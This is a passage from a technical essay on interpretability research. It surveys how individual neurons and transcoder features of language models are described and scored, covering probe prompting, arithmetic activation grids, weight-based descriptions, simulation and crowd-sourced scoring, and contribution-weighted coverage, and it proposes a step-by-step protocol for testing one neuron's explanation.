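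The circuit for the Dallas question also includes groups labelled "Hawaii Hilo" and "Las Vegas Nevada", although removing either one barely changes the probability of Austin. Their labels probably come from the prompts about Hawaii and Nevada, where these neurons contribute most. On the Dallas question, the neurons could be doing a weaker version of the same thing or something else. Labels chosen this way have the same problem as explanations built from top exemplars, with a much smaller corpus.

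### Prompts that vary one concept

When a neuron's description is based on fifty questions with the same wording, several explanations can fit. A neuron that fires on "Dallas" in "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" might respond to Dallas, to any city, or to the last word before a question mark. Prompts that change one thing at a time can separate these explanations.

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, label transcoder features of Gemma 2 2B by role. A language model picks out the main concepts in a prompt and writes four or five new prompts with similar wording, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". Fixed rules then assign each feature a role based on where it fires most in each new prompt. A feature that always peaks on "Texas" is labeled a detector for that word, and one that peaks on words like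 "is" and "the" whenever "Austin" comes next is labeled a "say Austin" feature.

One of Birardi and Paulo's examples is a feature with an activation of 3.6 on "is" in the Dallas prompt. From this prompt alone, it looks like a detector for "is". On the new prompts it also fires on "the" and "as", and it peaks at 63 on a "the" before "capital". They label it "say capital". Its activation on the original prompt is only about 6% of that peak, and the next word there is "Austin", so the label may not describe what the feature contributed. The rules name this kind of feature after a content word near its peaks, and most others after the word they peak on, so the names depend on where a feature fires most strongly. Probing with a few related prompts makes the peak more likely to be relevant to the task, but the labels still favor strong activations.

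Birardi and Paulo tested the labels by swapping entities. To swap Indiana for Minnesota, they suppressed the features labelled as Indiana's, amplified those labelled as Minnesota's, and checked whether the model named Minnesota's capital. As a control, they amplified and suppressed the same number of random features in the same layers.

| Question | Pairs | Successful swaps, labelled features | Successful swaps, random features |
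|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book in which a character appears | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of the painter of a picture | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The labelled features also did better than features chosen for their influence on the output, regardless of label. These rates are high partly because Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of labelled groups for each pair and searched for a better strength when the default failed. The random features had the same advantages, so the gap between them and the labelled features is still good evidence that the labels capture something real.

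The swaps are weaker evidence about how the features behave at ordinary activations, because most of the successful ones used amplification factors of around 2.4 or 6.9, which pushed the features well above their normal values.

Birardi and Paulo suggest that probing could also work on ordinary neurons. A neuron may respond to many things across a corpus but have a single clear role on a small set of related prompts. They haven't tested this, and most of their measurements assume that a feature is inactive on most tokens, which isn't true of a gated neuron. One could adapt the method by recording the neuron's contribution on each prompt instead of its peak activation.

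### A grid of sums

Arithmetic lets researchers vary the prompt systematically. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3 8B completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They ranked neurons by how much the answer changed when they replaced each neuron's activation with its value on a different problem. The model kept its accuracy when they left only the 200 or so top-ranked neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer unchanged and held the others at their mean activations.

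For each important neuron, they then drew a grid with the first number on one axis and the second on the other, and coloured each cell by the neuron's activation on that problem. Many grids show a simple pattern. Neuron 12439 in layer 24, for example, activates strongly on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, which form a diagonal band on the grid. Other neurons respond when one of the two numbers is in a certain range.

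A grid shows strong, weak and absent responses side by side, and can reveal a role that the neuron's top examples don't show. For example, the automatic description of L21/N10677 is about "and" before lists. On a grid for this neuron, sums ending in 1 would appear as regularly spaced diagonal lines, even if those activations were all too weak to be among its top examples from a web corpus.

To classify the neurons automatically, Nikankin and colleagues compared each grid with a list of possible rules. For neurons that promote particular answers directly, they first multiplied each activation by the logit that the neuron's output direction gives to the correct result, so that the grid showed the neuron's contribution to that result. They then measured the overlap between the problems with the highest values and the problems that a rule would select. They counted a neuron as following the rule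 if the overlap was above 0.6. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operator follow at least one rule.

The classification, unlike the grid, therefore depends on the highest values within the task. Those values may still be ordinary compared with the neuron's values on other text. The 91% may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers wrote the list of rules after looking at the neurons' patterns, and each neuron had many chances to match.

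Few tasks have inputs as orderly as arithmetic. A similar grid for state capitals could put cities on one axis and question types on the other, but the cities have no natural order, so a pattern would be harder to see.

### Descriptions from weights and circuits

A neuron's input weights determine what activates it, so in principle one can describe it without collecting examples that activate it. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, does this for neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. Six of that layer's attention heads spread their attention widely over the preceding tokens, so their combined output is close to a weighted average over those tokens. Each token in the vocabulary then adds a nearly fixed amount to a neuron's input. Gibson computes these amounts from the weights and a single sample text, using the text to estimate how the heads scale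 their attention.

For neuron 704, the tokens that add most to its input include "favour", "colour", "centre" and "BBC", and those that subtract most include "favor", "color", "center" and "Texas". The neuron appears to measure whether a text is in Commonwealth or American English. Because the contributions add up, the list describes the neuron's response over its whole range. One "colour" in a long American text would shift the input slightly, and a British newspaper article would shift it a lot. The top examples, however, might all be British articles about football or politics, and an explainer given only those could easily label the neuron "British news".

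This approach found hundreds of such neurons, including some that weren't active on the sample text. But it relies on the heads' attention depending only weakly on content, and it covers only one layer of a small, old model. In a gated neuron, the same words could also affect $x_{\text{gate}}$ and $x_{\text{in}}$ differently, so one would need to make two lists and work out how they interact.

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) use weights to describe transcoder features in every layer. Their first method, WeightLens, finds the tokens and earlier features that connect unusually strongly to a feature. It then keeps only the tokens that activate the feature when the model reads them. This worked for 59% of features in GPT-2 Small, 33% in Gemma 2 2B and 25% in Llama 3.2 1B. The rest depend too much on context for a list of tokens to describe them. WeightLens relies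 on the structure of a transcoder, so it doesn't apply directly to neurons.

Their second method, CircuitLens, does use a corpus. It samples 100 excerpts from across each feature's activation range, giving extra weight to the rare strong activations. It finds which earlier features and attention heads caused each activation, and groups excerpts with similar causes. An explainer then reads only the tokens that contributed to the activation. Features in layer 7 of Gemma 2 2B have an average of 4.5 such groups, so the same feature can activate for several reasons.

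CircuitLens can also trace what a feature leads the model to write. One feature fires on the word "on" and on certain verbs. That pattern would be hard to describe, but the feature's main effect is to produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on".

Golimblevskaia and colleagues use broad sampling because they expect a transcoder feature to have one meaning throughout its activation range. For neurons, they consider it sensible to look only at the highest activations, since the rest are "often noisy and unstructured". If they are right, broad sampling would add little for neurons. Grouping excerpts by their causes could help test this, because weaker activations that are mostly noise should have no consistent causes. One could run this analysis on neurons by using gradients instead of transcoder weights.

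### One neuron, many descriptions

A description of what a neuron does on one task may be wrong for another. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each arithmetic operator matter only for that operator. The others matter for at least one more operator, but they may not follow the same rule for each. The researchers therefore analysed the four operators separately, so a neuron could need four descriptions just for basic arithmetic.

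Computing a neuron's effects isn't especially slow. Arora and colleagues traced the circuits for 10,000 addition problems in about six hours on four GPUs, or under nine seconds of GPU time per problem. Probe prompting takes 14 to 24 minutes per prompt on a single cheaper GPU. The main drawback is that someone has to repeat the analysis for every new kind of question, whereas a label built from top examples only has to be looked up.

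A task-specific description also leaves out a neuron's other roles. Suppose that one of the "Bible verses" neurons in Monitor does make the model more likely to say that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. A description based on number comparisons would help explain the wrong answer, but it would give someone who removed the neuron to fix the model's arithmetic no reason to check whether the model's recall of scripture had changed. The exemplar-based label is more useful for identifying that possible side effect.

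A neuron's description could include both its effect and what makes it fire. For late neurons that act directly on the logits, the list of promoted tokens can be computed once and used for every task, because a neuron's output direction never changes. What makes the neuron fire can be recorded separately for each task. An early neuron's effects depend on what later layers do with its output, so both parts of its description would have to be task-specific.

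### Alone or with its group

A system can group neurons or other components before or after describing them. ADAG groups neurons first, while the system in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) has an AI agent write a task-specific description of each component, such as an attention head or an MLP, and then groups components with the same function. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* gives a language model existing descriptions of features or neurons and asks it to group them. On two-step questions about capitals, this method recovered a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts, so existing descriptions are often good enough to reveal a step in the studied model's reasoning. This doesn't show that the descriptions fit most of the neurons involved, because a few apt descriptions can be enough to identify a group.

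Whether a neuron needs its own description depends more on its having a distinct pattern than on the size of its contribution. In "226 − 68 =", many neurons each raise the logit of 158 slightly, for different reasons. If one neuron promotes results between 150 and 180 and another promotes numbers ending in 8, the only numbers that both promote are 158, 168 and 178. Labeling the whole group "subtraction" would hide how the neurons narrow down the answer, so each should have its own description, however small its effect.

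The hundred invented neurons that are slightly more active on sarcastic text are the opposite case. A description of any one of them would be almost entirely about something else, and the sarcasm is clear only when their activity is added together. It would be more accurate to describe the group and record that each neuron provides about 1% of the group's effect.

Current methods would have trouble finding that group. ADAG compares neurons in pairs, and if half of the texts were sarcastic, the activations of any two of these neurons would have a correlation of only about 0.01. Most of the neurons might also be discarded before the comparison. With a threshold of 0.5% of the output quantity, a hundred neurons that each contribute 0.4% would all be discarded, although together they contribute 40%. Researchers could look for such groups by adding up the contributions of all the discarded neurons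 on each prompt and checking whether the total changes with a concept of interest. If it did, they could describe the neurons' combined effect even if they couldn't describe the effect of any single neuron.

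## How can one test whether an explanation covers the activity that matters?

An explanation has to be tested on text or images that weren't used to write it, whether it comes from top exemplars, a weighted sum of concepts or an attribution profile. The usual test is a single score for how well the explanation predicts the neuron's activation. An explanation can score highly on this while missing most of the neuron's effect, as with the formula that mentioned only scripture.

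### Predicting activations from the explanation

Bills and colleagues introduced this check along with their explanations. A language model called the simulator reads the explanation and an excerpt, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the true activations $a_i$ and the predicted ones $s_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(s_i - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}}$$

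The correlation between the predictions and the true values is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

The score also depends on the excerpts. If they all come from the top of the neuron's activation range, the score mostly measures whether the explanation picks out the right tokens in text already known to activate the neuron. If they are random, a neuron that responds to something rare may hardly fire on any of them, so a stable score requires many excerpts. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually mix the two kinds. Choi and colleagues used the 20 held-out excerpts with the highest activations and five random ones, and computed one correlation over all their tokens. On this test, their automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55.

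The random excerpts are meant to penalise descriptions that are too broad, but five are too few to do this reliably. Suppose a neuron responds to something in 1% of excerpts, while its description fits 10%. Each random excerpt then has a 9% chance of being a false match, and there is a 62% chance that none of the five is. EleutherAI similarly criticises simulation because a simulator can mark a token such as "stop" in every context and still achieve a high correlation.

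The scale used to record activations can also hide weak ones. Choi and colleagues trained their simulator on activations converted to whole numbers from 0 to 10. If they rounded to the nearest whole number, an activation of 0.4 in a neuron that peaks at 10 would become 0.

### A high score for a sixth of the effect

Even a test with a perfect simulator and a complete corpus could still overlook some of a neuron's activity. For example, in a corpus of 1,000 tokens, a neuron's activation might be 10 on the 10 tokens with concept one, 1 on the 495 tokens with concept two, and 0 on the remaining 495. If the explanation mentions only concept one, the simulator predicts 10 on the concept-one tokens and 0.5, the average of the other 990, on each of those, because it can't tell them apart.

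The true and predicted activations both have a mean of 0.595. The mean of the squared true activations is 1.495. For the squared predictions it is 1.2475, and the mean product of prediction and truth happens to be 1.2475 as well. So

$$\mathrm{Var}(a) = 1.495 - 0.595^2 = 1.141$$

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \mathrm{Cov}(a, s) = 1.2475 - 0.595^2 = 0.893$$

$$r = \frac{0.893}{\sqrt{1.141 \times 0.893}} \approx 0.885$$

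That would be an excellent score for a real neuron. But if the neuron's effect is proportional to its activation and the baseline is zero, concept one accounts for 10 × 10 = 100 units of effect and concept two for 495 × 1 = 495. Concept two, which the explanation doesn't mention, accounts for 83% of the total effect.

Correlation multiplies two deviations from the mean for each token, and here both are large only on the ten tokens with concept one. Those ten tokens account for 0.876 of the 0.885 correlation. Other explanations of the same neuron can score much lower even though they cover more of its effect.

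| What the explanation mentions | Correlation | Rank correlation | Share of effect | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept one | 0.885 | 0.198 | 17% | 1% |
| Concept two | 0.375 | 0.956 | 83% | 49.5% |
| Both, without their strengths | 0.551 | 0.995 | 100% | 50.5% |
| Both, with strengths 10 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 50.5% |

Adding concept two to the explanation lowers its correlation from 0.885 to 0.551, unless the explanation also describes the response to concept two as weaker. A pipeline that generates many short descriptions and keeps the highest-scoring one would therefore discard the more complete description.

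Rank correlation replaces each activation with its place in the order from lowest to highest, so a few extreme values can't dominate it. In this example it ranks the explanations sensibly. But a real gated neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero, and the order of thousands of tiny activations may mean nothing. An explanation that was right about everything important could then have a low rank correlation.

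### Asking people about all inputs

Human ratings have a similar problem when raters see only the inputs that activate a neuron most. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that is active on pictures of a dog, a cat and another dog, but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. A rater who sees only the first three will agree that both "animal" and "pet" fit. The rating measures how many of the active inputs the explanation fits, which they call recall. It doesn't show whether the explanation also fits inputs that leave the neuron inactive, or whether it describes the neuron's lower activations.

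A follow-up study, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), tests explanations of image neurons on inputs from the whole range of activation. It estimates the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence in the image of the concept named in the explanation, as judged by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Having them label all 50,000 images in a dataset costs about \$600 for one explanation of one neuron, so the researchers needed a method that uses far fewer images.

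A small random sample won't do, because most concepts are rare and the sample might contain no example at all. The researchers instead favour the images that contribute most to the correlation. If $\bar{a}_i$ and $\bar{c}_i$ are the activation and the concept's presence on image $i$, each with its mean subtracted and divided by its standard deviation, the best probability of choosing that image is

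$$q^*(x_i) \propto |\bar{a}_i \, \bar{c}_i|$$

$\bar{c}_i$ is unknown until raters have seen the images, so the researchers estimate it with SigLIP. They use the estimate to guide four fifths of the draws and make the rest uniformly at random. To correct for the unequal sampling, they weight each result by the image's probability under uniform sampling divided by its actual probability. An image that was ten times as likely to be chosen therefore counts a tenth as much. The uniform draws ensure that no weight exceeds five. This method, called model-guided importance sampling, reaches the same accuracy with about a thirteenth of the images.

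A model that can guess the concept helps but isn't essential. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, an earlier version of the paper, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) also tried choosing images according to the square of the activation alone. This was less accurate than using SigLIP but much better than uniform sampling.

Raters are also wrong about 23% of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 500 of the 50,000 images show a lizard, a single rater would mark about 385 of them, but also more than 11,000 images without one. The researchers therefore collect several ratings per image and use Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that the concept is present. With a prior probability of 5% and three raters, the probability rises to 66% if all three say yes and to 15% if only two do. A majority vote would treat the concept as certainly present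 in both cases. The prior can be the same for all images or come from SigLIP.

This reduces the number of ratings needed by about a factor of three. Together, the two techniques cut the cost of scoring 1,000 explanations from roughly \$90,000 to \$2,160, with 180 images per explanation and three raters per image.

The 1,000 explanations came from five methods, applied to 100 neurons in a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 in a late layer of ViT-B/16. Oikarinen and Weng's linear explanations did best, even when limited to one concept each. The researchers think this is because theirs was the only method designed to fit the whole range of activation. Two methods built on language models didn't beat the simpler ones. These were MAIA, an agent that can generate and edit images to test hypotheses, and Describe-and-Dissect, which describes the most activating images. The researchers attribute this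 result to the two methods' uneven quality and their focus on the most activating images, which makes the descriptions too specific.

Linear explanations may have scored highest partly because they use SigLIP both to select concepts and to set the prior for combining the ratings. With a uniform prior, their lead over CLIP-Dissect on ViT-B/16 shrank from 0.09 to 0.01. The best average correlation was only about 0.2, so no method described these neurons well.

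### Why sampling everything isn't enough

*Beyond Top Activations* solves a sampling problem. For the invented neuron, its method would find the correct correlation for "concept one", 0.885, from a small sample. It would also concentrate on the tokens that cause the blind spot. In a larger corpus with the same proportions, and with accurate guesses about the concept, about 137 of 180 draws would contain concept one and 21 would contain concept two.

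The researchers chose correlation because it had passed two sanity checks in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. One check deletes half of the concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too specific, and the other adds false labels, which makes it too general. A reliable measure's score should drop in both cases. Only five of 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation computed on a mixture of top and random examples, the version common for language models, didn't pass.

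Oikarinen and colleagues present these checks as necessary but not sufficient, and the invented neuron illustrates why. If we start from perfect predictions and set a random half of them to zero, the correlation falls from 1 to about 0.66. If we instead set the predictions to zero for all of concept two, which accounts for 98% of the tokens where the neuron is active, the correlation falls only to 0.885. The check deletes labels regardless of activation, whereas explanations built from top exemplars lose the labels for weak activations.

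Intersection over union has a different weakness, because its score depends on the cut-off for counting the neuron as active. If any activation above zero counts, "concept one" scores 10/505, or 2%. If only the top percentile counts, it scores 100%.

### Scores for each part of the range

One remedy is to score the explanation separately at different activation levels. When Paulo and colleagues compared ways of choosing excerpts for SAE features, they computed separate detection and fuzzing scores for each tenth of a feature's activation range.

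To adapt this to a neuron, one could use bands such as the 50th to 90th percentile, the 90th to 99th and the top percentile. A language model would read the explanation and then try to distinguish excerpts in a band from excerpts where the neuron's activation is near its median. For the invented neuron, the explanation "concept one" would let the language model recognise every excerpt from the top percentile but none with concept two. Reporting each band's share of the total effect alongside its score would show how much this failure matters.

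Detection works better here than a correlation within each band, because narrowing the range lowers a correlation even when the explanation is just as accurate there. For example, if an explanation has a correlation of 0.7 over the whole range, and its errors are equally large everywhere, its correlation within a band with half the spread is 0.44.

Detection is also cheap. Paulo and colleagues estimate that using Llama 70B to score 100,000 features on 100 excerpts each costs \$588, about a sixth of the price of the cheaper kind of simulation. Detection scores agreed with human ratings about as well as simulation scores did (rank correlations of 0.59 and 0.60). Scoring both polarities of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B at that rate would cost around \$5,400. Nobody appears to have done this separately for each activation quantile, although Kopf and colleagues came close by scoring GPT-2 XL neurons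 on each quarter of their activation range.

A poor score in the lower bands doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is wrong. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that such scores mix up how good the explanation is, how well the scoring works and how interpretable the unit is. Scoring a rival explanation written from excerpts in that band can help identify the problem. If the rival scores well, the original explanation has missed something. If neither does, there may be no pattern to find, or the scorer may be unable to recognise one.

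### Scores weighted by contribution

Another option, which seems to be unpublished for neurons, is to weight each token in the correlation by the size of the neuron's contribution. Measuring that contribution relative to zero, the obvious choice, makes the blind spot worse. The invented neuron's silent tokens then get no weight, which leaves only the tokens with concept one and those with concept two. The explanation "concept one" separates these perfectly, so its correlation rises from 0.885 to 1.

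It is better to ask how much of the neuron's contribution falls on tokens that the explanation fits. Let $c_i$ be the contribution on token $i$, and $e_i$ the probability, according to a judge who can't see the activations, that the explanation applies there. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_i |c_i| \, e_i}{\sum_i |c_i|}$$

"Concept one" has a coverage of 17% and "concept two" has 83%. An explanation that fits all text would have a coverage of 100%, so one should also report the share of tokens the explanation fits. Coverage divided by that share is 17 for concept one, 1.7 for concept two and 1 for an explanation that fits everything. As concept one shows, a short label can be very specific and still leave out most of the effect.

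To estimate coverage, one can draw 100 tokens with probabilities proportional to $|c_i|$ and count how many the explanation fits, then draw another 100 uniformly to estimate the share of all tokens it fits. For the invented neuron, about 17 of the tokens in the weighted sample would contain concept one. As with the snowmobile channel, small side effects could lower the coverage of an explanation that correctly describes the neuron's main function, so the calculation is worth repeating with signed contributions.

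### Intervening only at ordinary activations

Scores based on activations can't show whether an explanation accounts for the neuron's effect on the rest of the model. Bills and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. Its firing might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The explanation "fires on full stops" would predict its activations equally well in both cases.

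*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* includes a test by intervention. To check whether a neuron carries the concept of years, for instance, the researchers replace its activation with the value it takes on a different input and record how often the model's behaviour changes as expected. Even the most confident of OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons had "little to no causal efficacy". A single neuron may be too weak to change the behaviour even when its explanation is right, but these explanations were also poor predictors of when the neurons fire.

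Paulo and colleagues developed a test that scores descriptions of a feature's effect on output. They generate text with and without altering the feature, then measure how much the altered text, compared with the normal text, raises the probability a second model assigns to the description. They compare interventions of the same overall strength, because a strong enough intervention can make any model repeat one thing, which is easy to describe. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores, which rate descriptions of a feature's inputs, tended to do slightly better on this test. Some features that look uninterpretable from their inputs therefore have an effect on output that can be described.

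Neither test is limited to ordinary activations. One could restrict an intervention to these by replacing the neuron's activation with the mean only when it falls between its 1st and 99th percentiles. The experiments on negative gate inputs showed that such partial interventions are feasible, but the researchers didn't compare those results with any explanation.

A judge who sees only the text and the explanation could sort the ordinary tokens by whether the explanation applies. The researcher would then ablate the neuron on one token at a time and measure the change in the logit of the correct next token. If the explanation covers the neuron's ordinary activity, the changes should be larger on tokens where the explanation applies. Repeating the test with another neuron's explanation would provide a control. The explanation would have to include what the neuron promotes to predict the direction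 of the change.

For the invented neuron, the explanation "concept one" applies to none of the 990 ordinary tokens, so it predicts no concentrated effect among them. Ablating the neuron to zero on those tokens would remove 83% of its total effect, all of it on text with concept two. (With the mean as the baseline, the tokens where the neuron is silent would change too, by more than those with concept two. The judge should therefore consider whether a concept's absence explains an effect.)

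### A protocol for one neuron

Suppose attribution identifies a neuron that affects the model's answer to the question about 9.8 and 9.11, and the neuron's explanation is "Bible verses". The steps below combine the tests above with the controls from earlier sections. Nobody has published them as a procedure, and the sample sizes are guesses.

1. Ablate the neuron on this token, using the same baseline as the attribution. If the output barely changes, alone or together with similar neurons, the problem may be the attribution, and the explanation remains untested.

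2. Look up the activation's quantile for its polarity, in a corpus that resembles the prompt. If it is ordinary, collect 50 excerpts at about the same quantile and 50 near the median, and have a judge use the explanation to tell them apart. It counts against the explanation if the judge gets fewer than about 60 of the 100 right, or does no better than with another neuron's explanation. A label as narrow as "Bible verses" will often fail here, but it could still be right about this prompt.

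3. Rewrite the prompt in ten ways that keep the supposed concept and ten that remove it while changing as little else as possible. Asking which is heavier, 9.8 kg or 9.11 kg, should make the numbers look less like verses. It counts against the explanation if the neuron contributes just as much without the concept, or if its contribution varies as much among the rewordings as it does between the two sets.

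4. Draw 100 tokens from similar prompts in proportion to the neuron's contribution, and 100 uniformly. It counts against the explanation if it fits no larger a share of the weighted sample than of the uniform one. If it fits a larger share but still only a small one, the explanation is incomplete.

5. Ablate the neuron on ordinary tokens from those prompts, one at a time. It counts against the explanation if the output changes as much where the explanation doesn't apply as where it does.

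6. Write a rival explanation from excerpts at the neuron's current quantile, and repeat steps 2 to 5 with new samples. If "number comparisons" predicts the contributions better than "Bible verses" does, that is the strongest evidence that the original explanation is wrong for this answer, even if it still describes the top exemplars perfectly.
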